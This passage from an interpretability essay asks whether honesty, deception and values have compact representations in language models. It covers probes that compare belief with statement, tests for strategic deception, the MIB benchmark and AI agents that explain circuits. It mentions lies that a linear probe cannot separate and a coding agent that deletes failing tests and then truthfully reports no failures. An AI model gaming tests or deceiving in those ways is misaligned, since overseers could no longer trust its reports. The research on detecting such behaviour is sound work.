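Sometimes the two kinds of description correspond simply, as when one direction triggers refusal. But a mental state might instead consist of several simpler ones, or the network might represent the same thing differently depending on how someone phrases a question. The hardest case is a state that emerges from a process with no description much shorter than the process itself. Looking for its counterpart in the network might be what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. In Ryle's example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries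 and offices and then asks where the University is, not realising that the University is the way these are organised.

The conclusion seems right, but it doesn't imply that deception is spread out. The belief, the statement and the aim could each occupy a single direction. The model could even have a variable for deception itself.

Nor does a state without a location have to be hard to explain. The essay gives the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves. The program knows that one move is better than another, but this knowledge lies in the search as a whole. Programmers write such searches by hand and understand them very well. (A typical search also ends with a score for the chosen move, so it isn't a perfect example of a missing variable.)

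In the discussion under the essay, a commenter objected that for each such state, some part of the network must implement it, even if that part is the whole network, and that narrowing it down to half the network would be useful. Smith replied that if the whole model implements a state, it is a mistake to look for a part or circuit that implements it. They agree that some mental states have simple counterparts in the network and that others may not, so whether a particular state has one is an empirical question.

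### Taking a lie apart

If a network represents each term of a relation, researchers can explain the relation without finding a separate variable for it. Suppose a model represents a statement as true ($b = 1$) or false ($b = -1$), and also represents whether it is about to assert the statement ($s = 1$) or deny it ($s = -1$). What it says conflicts with what it believes when $b$ and $s$ differ. Two neurons are enough to detect this:

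$$\text{mismatch} = \max(0,\ b - s - 1) + \max(0,\ s - b - 1).$$

This is 1 if the model denies something it represents as true or asserts something it represents as false, and 0 otherwise.

A model without these two neurons may still lie, but no linear probe could reliably detect its lies from $b$ and $s$. On a graph of $b$ against $s$, the two kinds of lie are at opposite corners of a square and the two kinds of honest answer are at the other two, so no straight line separates the lies from the honest answers. A researcher who had found $b$ and $s$ separately could still detect the lies by comparing them.

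If the training examples contain only assertions, a probe could also score perfectly on them by reading $b$ alone, because every lie has $b = -1$ and every honest answer has $b = 1$. It would then misclassify an honest denial of a false statement as a lie. Something like this may contribute to the failures of deception probes on new kinds of examples, but it can't fully explain them.

The commenter proposed a detector based on the same comparison. If models represent facts simply, researchers could detect whenever a model believes one thing and says another. This would catch all intentional lying, including strategic deception, so a model that never triggered the detector would not be strategically deceptive.

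Smith doubted several of these steps. A model that represents "Paris is in France" simply may not represent "this safeguard is adequate" in the same way. The detector also has to identify which fact an answer is about. And a model can bullshit, saying what someone wants to hear regardless of whether it is true. In the example, $s$ would then not depend on $b$ at all, and the detector would flag the answer only when it happened to be false.

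True statements can also deceive. A coding agent that has deleted the failing tests can truthfully report that no tests failed. But a model playing a role can say things it doesn't believe without trying to deceive anyone. The comparison therefore has to include what the model expects the listener to believe, and whether it chooses its words to produce that belief.

Smith and a co-author divide strategic deception into abilities that could be studied separately: modelling the world, itself and its users, pursuing long-term goals, and hiding its reasoning. They note that a strategic deceiver would act differently in different circumstances, while a model trained always to say that the sky is green would not. Researchers could test for this difference by editing the model's representation of what the listener already knows. A strategic deceiver should abandon a lie it now expects the listener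 to see through, while a model with a fixed habit should repeat it.

### One word for many mechanisms

The word "values" covers keeping promises, refusing bribes, being kind to strangers and much else. People group these behaviours for their own purposes, so the grouping gives little reason to expect a single mechanism behind them. Models seem to learn different kinds of planning piecemeal, and they could learn values the same way.

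In that case, measuring how concentrated "values" are would be misleading. Suppose ten behaviours each depend equally on five attention heads, and no two behaviours share a head. A researcher who removes heads one at a time and averages the damage over all ten behaviours will find 50 heads with small, equal effects, and a participation ratio of 50. For each behaviour on its own, the ratio is five. Explaining all ten behaviours would take longer than explaining one, but the other nine would not make any one of them harder to explain.

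So this argument gives reason to expect many mechanisms, each possibly compact. It also suggests measuring how concentrated specific behaviours are, such as admitting a mistake in code, before doing the same for honesty or values in general.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI models are complex systems, like the weather or a living organism. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak, nonlinear connections, and their most important properties emerge from all of these together. They think that trying to understand a model from its neurons up is hopeless, much like trying to predict the weather by following every molecule.

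They also argue that explanations have to be short. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a description that short could capture what the model does, the model could probably have been far smaller. A short description also tends to leave out rare cases, which are often where the risks are.

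The size comparison counts against trying to explain everything a model does at once. The explanation of induction is short because it leaves out what the model knows about geography, and an explanation of lying could leave that out too. Induction and honesty can occur in the same model, so the complexity of the whole model can't explain why one is easier to understand than the other. A size-based explanation would have to show that honesty depends on much more of the model than induction does, which is the point in dispute.

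Rare cases are a more serious concern. If an explanation is right in 99.9% of a million conversations about whether a model will be honest, it is still wrong in a thousand of them. A model that deceives people only in unusual situations might do so in those thousand conversations.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue mainly against using neurons and circuits as the units of analysis. They recommend studying and controlling representations, meaning patterns of activity across many neurons, and report using this approach to make models more honest. In effect, they are looking for subspace localization, and they don't conclude that honesty lacks a compact representation.

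Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The two suggest that some concepts may be too widely distributed for autoencoders to find. But since a simpler method did better, the result is at least as much evidence of a problem with autoencoders as of widely distributed concepts.

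### When can a system be taken apart?

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gave a more precise account of when researchers can study parts separately. His example is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room soon reach about the same temperature, but differences between rooms last for days.

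Suppose two rooms have two cubicles each. Heat flows at rate $r$ per degree of difference between cubicles in the same room, and at a much lower rate $\varepsilon$ between each cubicle and its counterpart in the other room. Temperature differences within a room shrink at a rate of about $2r$, and the difference between the rooms' average temperatures shrinks at a rate of $2\varepsilon$. If $r$ is 100 times $\varepsilon$, temperatures even out within each room about 100 times as fast as they do between the rooms.

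Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. If $\varepsilon$ were close to $r$, nobody could understand one room without following every cubicle in the other.

Parts of a model can be far apart and still form a subsystem that is separable from everything else. Simon identifies social groups by who interacts with whom rather than by where people live, and notes that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances. Similarly, a previous-token head and an induction head form a tightly interacting subsystem even though they are in different layers.

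Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature. Paul Cilliers, who introduced a reprint of Simon's paper, found this "a little optimistic", because the connections between subsystems are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict. Simon himself noted an exception in the economy, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others, but consumers interact strongly with nearly every industry.

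In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson examine how scientists analyze systems through decomposition, which divides an activity into simpler tasks, and localization, which assigns those tasks to parts. Bechtel writes in *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997) that scientists often begin by assigning a whole activity to one part, as Broca did with speech. Later they divide the activity among several parts, as Wernicke did, and then they discover feedback between those parts. Bechtel and Richardson call the result an integrated system.

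In an integrated system, each part has its own function, but other parts constantly change how it performs that function. The whole activity can't be assigned to one part, and studying the parts in isolation can mislead. If honesty works like this, researchers will learn little about it by removing one component at a time.

Philosophers disagree about whether integration can rule out explanation by decomposition and localization altogether. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some explanations in systems neuroscience use neither. Bechtel answers similar claims with the example of the macaque visual system, in which researchers have identified 32 regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of all those possible. Despite these connections, different regions process colour, shape and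 movement.

A transformer has less feedback than a brain. While it processes a token, later layers can't send anything back to earlier ones. Feedback occurs only when the model processes its own output as input. It may therefore be easier to interpret how a model decides to tell one lie than how it maintains the lie over a long conversation.

Parts can depend heavily on each other without feedback, though, as backup heads do. Researchers can measure this. Let $D(A)$ be the damage to a behaviour from removing a group of parts $A$, and let

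$$I(A, B) = D(A \cup B) - D(A) - D(B).$$

If two groups contribute independently, $I$ is close to 0. If either group is sufficient on its own, removing one causes no damage but removing both causes complete failure, so $I$ equals the damage from removing both. Honesty would be nearly decomposable if researchers could sort the relevant parts into groups so that parts interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups.

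### Storing a disposition once

There is also reason to expect a disposition that affects many behaviours to be compact, because a network may need fewer connections if it computes the disposition once and reuses the result in later parts.

Suppose 20 cues, such as signs that the user is a child, should each make a model more cautious in 30 behaviours. Connecting every cue directly to every behaviour takes 600 connections, while connecting the cues to one shared variable, and that variable to the behaviours, takes 50.

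This saving depends on how similar the behaviours are. If $c_i$ is the strength of cue $i$ and $y_j$ is the tendency towards behaviour $j$, the direct version is

$$y_j = \sum_i M_{ij}\, c_i.$$

One shared variable can replace the direct connections only if $M_{ij} = a_i b_j$, which means that the cues matter in the same proportions for every behaviour. The network can then compute $g = \sum_i a_i c_i$ and set $y_j = b_j g$. Otherwise the network needs several shared variables, and the minimum is the rank of $M$. With a rank of 12, the shared version takes $12 \times 50 = 600$ connections and saves nothing.

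So the argument predicts a shared variable only when the same considerations bear on many behaviours in similar ways, not whenever behaviours share a name. Even then, a network might learn a separate mechanism for each behaviour and never replace them with a common one, because training doesn't directly minimise the number of connections.

Persona vectors and emergent misalignment fit the prediction, since one direction can change many behaviours. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, provides more direct evidence that models share information in this way. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes some information available to many specialised processes at once.

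The researchers looked for directions that represent what a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at one token affects the final layer at that token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the weights that turn the final layer into token scores gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

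In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" direction made it answer "rugby". The researchers also split the model's fuller representation of each concept into a small part made up of these directions, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they prevented the remainder from affecting the small part, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

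In another experiment relevant to dispositions, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After training, concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared among the active directions, and removing them undid most of the improvement. At least in this case, what the model would say about its conduct and how it behaved came to depend on the same representations.

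But models don't send everything through this shared channel. When the model had to continue a story in the past tense, it used the right tense without the concept "past" becoming active in the channel. The concept appeared only when the researchers asked when the story took place. *J-Space*, Hugging Face's commentary on the paper, describes a model that seems to have two routes for using the fact that a text is in Spanish. One supports automatic language processing and the other supports reports and flexible reasoning, and the intervention disrupts only the second. A habit such as flattering users might also bypass the shared channel.

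And as in the sycophancy example, the computation that sets a compact variable may itself involve much of the network.

### Spread out in every basis?

Whether a skill looks distributed often depends on the basis used to describe it, as it did for modular multiplication. Finding that honesty is distributed over neurons would therefore be weak evidence that honesty is distributed by nature.

Choosing the right basis can also make localization trivial. The activations $(3, 4)$ involve two neurons, but in a basis with one axis along that direction they become $(5, 0)$. Such a basis exists for any single set of activations, so finding one is a discovery only if the same direction also works on new inputs.

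If 12 independent variables control a model's honest behaviours, no change of basis will reduce them to one. Counting these variables therefore gives "spread out" a meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of units, at least when the relationships are roughly linear. But the count could still differ between models, because training affects how skills share parts of the model. It would then reflect how a particular model learned honesty rather than the nature of honesty.

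### Do human values have a seat in the brain?

Many brain regions seem to be involved in human values, and people often say that values have no single location in the brain. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex track how good different options are, while the basal ganglia, deeper in the brain, learn from dopamine signals about unexpected rewards. In these examples "value" means expected reward, but a person's commitment to fairness probably also depends on language, memory and culture. Finding that these different kinds of value involve different regions doesn't show that any one of them is spread out.

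The comparison with language models has other limits. Evolution produced hunger and language at very different times, and they depend on different brain systems. A language model consists of similar layers, and most of its training has a single objective, predicting text, so there is less reason to expect its values to come from separate systems. But it learns about values from what people write, so it may learn to apply them as inconsistently as people do.

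"No single seat" is also a claim about brain regions, which correspond to a model's components rather than its directions. Brain scans average over many thousands of neurons, so they could miss a pattern that several regions share. Lashley's experiments on rats also showed that a skill can depend on many parts of the brain because it combines several specialised abilities.

On the workspace theory, a value could influence many decisions without being located in any one place. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who support the theory and wrote a commentary on Anthropic's results, say the workspace lets largely independent processors share information. A promise might affect someone's choices this way whenever they think of it, wherever the brain stores the memory. The analogy with models is again imperfect. Anthropic's researchers point out that a transformer has no clearly separate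 input processors, and that it shares information in a single pass through the layers instead of through loops.

### What would settle the matter?

Successful steering doesn't distinguish between the two views, because it may reveal only a place where the disposition can be controlled. A better test is to change the cues that normally affect the disposition while holding the suspected shared variable fixed. To test caution, for example, researchers could tell the model that the user is a child but keep the variable at its value for an adult, then see which behaviours still change.

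| Experiment | Result that favours a shared variable | Result that favours spread-out mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cues but hold the variable fixed | Most behaviours stop responding to the cues | Most behaviours still respond |
| Test more and more behaviours | The number of variables needed levels off | The number keeps growing |
| Remove groups of parts separately and together | A few groups account for the damage, with little interaction between them | Interactions between groups are as large as the groups' own effects |

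The first two results in the right-hand column could also mean that each behaviour has its own small mechanism. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the removals for one narrow behaviour at a time. If admitting a mistake in code still depended on hundreds of strongly interacting parts, in every basis anyone tried, that would be good evidence that at least this kind of honesty is spread out in that model.

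The corresponding test for deception is to edit the model's representations of the fact, its own answer and what the listener knows, one at a time. If each edit changes the model's output as predicted, a few compact variables explain the lie, even if none of them represents deception.

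## What else could explain why narrow skills were understood first?

Modular addition and induction are more concentrated than honesty, but they also differ from it in other ways. They have exact right answers and short algorithms. Researchers chose them partly because they looked solvable, and studied them first in small networks. These properties tend to occur together, so we can't tell from a list of explained skills which property made them easier to interpret.

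### A right answer to check against

Researchers can measure exactly how much an intervention harms a network's ability to add, because every sum has one right answer, but they can't measure harm to its kindness that exactly.

Even simple tasks leave researchers some choice in how to define them. Mueller and colleagues pair each input in their benchmark, MIB, with a slightly different one for activation patching. They point out that the second input largely defines the task. If it contains a randomly chosen name, for example, the experiment tests how the model picks the right name over a random one, which isn't the same as how it produces the right name. Someone studying honesty has to make many more choices like this, and each could lead to a different circuit.

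But an exact specification isn't enough to make a skill easy to understand. Every athlete in Google DeepMind's study had one correct sport, and the researchers still mostly failed to explain how the model looked it up. The chess puzzles also had a known best move.

### How long is the shortest explanation?

The description length of something is the number of bits in the shortest description from which someone could reconstruct it. A table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer. The instruction "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" is enough to reconstruct the table and takes about 500 bits as plain text. No such rule exists for arbitrary facts, so recording which of three equally common sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes about 2,400 bits.

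These figures describe behaviour, and an explanation also has to cover the mechanism. Let $E$ be an explanation and $D$ the results of the interventions it should predict. The total cost is

$$L(E) + L(D \mid E),$$

where the second term is the number of bits needed to correct the explanation's mistakes. A vague explanation is short but needs many corrections. A complete list of the weights needs none but is enormous.

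By this measure, modular addition is simple even in a network that uses hundreds of neurons for it. It takes about 22 bits to specify which five of the 56 possible frequencies the network uses, and adding more neurons of the same kind would hardly lengthen the description. For ordinary arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues matched about 2,900 neurons to rules for each operation. If each rule takes 20 bits to write down, the list for one operation takes 58,000 bits.

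That figure is only an upper limit. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right that the same models add with waves, a much shorter description may exist. No general procedure can find the shortest description of everything, and a description's length also depends on which concepts we take for granted. As with localization, we risk circularity, because we may count a skill as having a short algorithm only after someone has found that algorithm.

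Still, description length fits the contrast between addition and athletes better than concentration over neurons does. This account would be more convincing if researchers could measure description length before anyone tried to explain the network, which they can do when they build the network from a known program.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

A model might also produce the same behaviour in different ways on different inputs, so one explanation would cover only some of those inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for signs of this in five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects. They formed a shared circuit from the units selected in at least half of the examples.

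The shared circuit covered a median of 89% of each example's own circuit when the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 4% when they were single neurons.

The second figure doesn't necessarily mean that the models use many mechanisms for each task. In a modular addition network, neurons with different phases are most active on different sums, so the most important neurons would change from one example to the next even though one formula describes all of these neurons. To count mechanisms, researchers would need to know whether the same rule predicts the neurons' activity across examples.

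The heads and layers that recurred were not specific to their tasks. With one method of estimating effects, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. But removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's.

The choice of method also greatly affected which units were included in a circuit. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they shared, divided by the number in at least one of them. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits of heads and layers with an overlap of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. A claim that one skill is more concentrated than another therefore needs support from more than one method.

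### Which attempts become known?

Concentrated skills could seem easier to explain just because researchers chose to study more of them. Suppose there are 50 concentrated skills and 50 spread-out ones, and researchers succeed in explaining half of the skills they attempt of each kind. If they attempt 40 concentrated skills and 10 spread-out ones, they will explain 20 and 5. Four fifths of the explained skills will be concentrated, even though both kinds are equally easy to explain.

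Researchers have reason to study narrow skills, because many of their tools are designed to find small circuits. They also tend to publish their successes. Google DeepMind's report on athletes is unusual in describing a failure at length.

Lindsey and colleagues used diagrams called attribution graphs to trace the word "rabbit" back through a model's features. Anthropic reported that these graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight for roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers had trouble with long prompts, long chains of internal reasoning, and obscure people or topics for which their transcoder had no features. The graphs were also less useful when an answer didn't depend on a single token, and for explaining why the model had not done something.

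Some of these failures have little to do with how spread out a skill is. A missing feature, for instance, is a fault in the tool. Failures on long chains of reasoning better fit the idea that long algorithms are hard to explain. The researchers picked the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure of a quarter can't serve as a success rate for prompts in general.

### A benchmark with some less familiar tasks

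Mueller and colleagues partly avoided this selection problem. They chose two of MIB's four tasks because researchers had studied them extensively, and the other two because researchers had not. The well-studied tasks are the "Mary and John" sentences and arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits. The other two are multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, with the answer stated in the prompt, and the ARC science questions, which have an easy and a challenging version.

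One of MIB's scores measures how closely circuits of different sizes match the full model. If $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit with a fraction $k$ of the model's connections, the score is

$$\int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Zero is a perfect score, and random circuits score about 0.7. The table shows the best score that any of the tested methods achieved.

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
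|---|---|---|
| Names (well studied) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic (well studied) | not tested | 0.00 |
| Colours | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| ARC, easy | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ARC, challenging | not tested | 0.18 |

In Llama, the methods did best on the tasks that researchers already knew well, as one would expect if the methods had been developed on tasks that suit them. But in Gemma, the methods did almost as well on the easy science questions as on the names. The tasks also differ in other ways, such as the number of training examples, which is 34,400 for addition but only 110 for colours.

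These scores can't show whether compact circuits are easier to find, because circuit size is already part of the score. If faithfulness rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the circuit grows to a fraction $s$ of the model's connections, and then stays at 1, the score is $s/2$. A score of 0.01 would then correspond to 2% of the connections and a score of 0.18 to 36%. But a poor search for a compact circuit could also produce 0.18. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also points out that MIB's circuits consist of whole heads and MLP layers, so a skill that looks spread out in MIB could still involve few neurons.

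MIB's other track is closer to testing an explanation. Researchers propose a variable that the model might compute, search for it in the activations, and test whether changing it has the predicted effect. For example, a person would carry a 1 when adding 17 + 25, but nothing when adding 30 + 47. If a model has a "carry" variable, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should change the answer from 42 to 32.

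This worked well for the colour questions. In Llama, changing the variable for the answer letter had the predicted effect 94% of the time, averaged over layers, and changing the one for the answer's position in the list did so 77% of the time. Changing the carry variable had the predicted effect only 54% of the time, and 65% in the best layer. In Gemma, the results for the carry variable were no better than chance.

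In the same model, arithmetic had the best circuit score and the worst score for a variable. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, which would fit both existing accounts of how these models do arithmetic, since neither involves carrying. Researchers had found the right parts, but that didn't help much while they were testing the wrong algorithm.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results of a later open competition on MIB. A new method raised accuracy on a variable for a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%, but accuracy on the carry variable stayed at 65% in the best layer. They warn that very flexible methods can "find" variables that the model doesn't contain.

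The ranking of circuit methods also depends on which score is used. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) tested a method that accounts for interactions between parts of a model. Across twelve model-task pairs, its circuits differed from the full model's behaviour by an average of 0.24, compared with 0.92 for a rival method. The rival did better on the area under the faithfulness curve, mostly because its circuits favoured the right answer even more strongly than the full model does.

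### Small networks

The most complete explanations come from small networks. Barez and colleagues classify the networks used for modular arithmetic as toy models, and the Sokoban network is also small. Larger models have more parts to search, and each test takes longer. Mueller and colleagues excluded any method that would take more than a week to run, and they report exact patching of every connection only for their two smallest models.

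But some results carry over to larger models. The account of induction developed in models with a few layers also describes heads in models with billions of weights. On the names task, the best circuit scores are about as good for Llama-3.1-8B as for GPT-2 small, which has 117 million weights. These scores are evidence about finding circuits, however, and explaining them may still get harder with size, as the partial account of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads suggests.

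Model size is also hard to separate from the difficulty of the skill, because researchers can't study how a small model does something it can't do. GPT-2 small answers 3% of the easy science questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-8B answers 93%.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of neurons in a multi-layer perceptron that still gives the network's answer to one input when all the other neurons are removed. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case of this problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

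The problem is harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, because even checking a proposed circuit can take an enormous search. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that the problem remains intractable under several kinds of approximation.

Knowing in advance that the circuit is small doesn't solve the problem either. There are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose ten neurons from 512, and the number grows rapidly with the size of the circuit. The proofs make it very unlikely that any method can avoid this kind of growth in the worst case, so a compact skill can be extremely hard to locate.

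An easier, less ambitious search is to remove neurons one at a time until the answer changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most 512 removals in a network of 512 neurons. The remaining circuit still gives the right answer and includes at least one neuron it needs to do so, but it may also include many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues think common search methods often find circuits of this kind, which would help explain why circuits vary so much between methods. The difference between matching a few inputs and matching all of them may also explain why some circuits, such as Drori's pronoun circuits, pass their original tests but fail on new inputs.

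These results cover the worst case, and training might produce networks whose structure makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Their proofs also concern finding the smallest circuit, which isn't always necessary for an explanation. Nanda and colleagues looked for waves, and explained most of how a network does modular addition without finding the smallest set of neurons that could do it.

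### Separating the explanations

To find out which of these factors matters, researchers would have to vary them independently and ask people who haven't seen the resulting networks before to interpret them. AI agents could make this practical, since explaining even one circuit by hand can take a day or more.

The closest study so far is *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026). It uses 84 small transformers, each compiled from a known program, such as one that tracks what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Further training makes the weights look more natural but keeps each step of the program in the same part of the transformer, so the researchers know what every part does.

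AI agents received each circuit, proposed a role for each of its parts and tried to test those proposals. The best agent correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. Descriptions of single parts were less accurate, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly because of weak experiments or faulty code.

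Khan and colleagues wanted to compare agents rather than kinds of circuit. The circuits have about two parts on average and never more than ten, and the agents didn't have to find them. But the same approach could support a study that separates concentration from the length of the algorithm:

1. Before training any networks, publish a list of 20 short programs and 20 long ones.
2. Train two networks on each program, one that keeps each step in a few neurons and one that spreads it over many. Check that both follow the program, have the same size and are equally accurate.
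3. Give the networks to people and AI agents who don't know the hypothesis, with the same tools and time limit for everyone.
4. Score each explanation by how well it predicts the results of new interventions, and publish every attempt, including the failures.

If concentration matters, participants should do better on the concentrated version of the same program. If they explained 80% of the 40 concentrated networks and 50% of the 40 spread-out ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error. If the algorithm's length matters instead, they should do better on short programs in both versions.

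Researchers could test the other explanations by adding conditions to the experiment. They could place the same circuit in a larger network, write programs that use different methods for different inputs, or tell only some participants exactly what the task is.

Scoring by interventions matters because an agent can guess the task without understanding the network. When Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. The programs also have to be new, because an agent may have memorised published results. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Claude could list the heads in the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles from memory, without running any experiments.

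Results from built networks might not carry over to ordinary language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the best explanations of the small circuits. But when Khan and colleagues tested three agents on a ten-part circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Gemini described only one part correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight. Gemini often mistook activity that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. A second part of the study should therefore draw tasks at random from a long list and measure how concentrated each one is in an ordinary language model before asking anyone to explain it.
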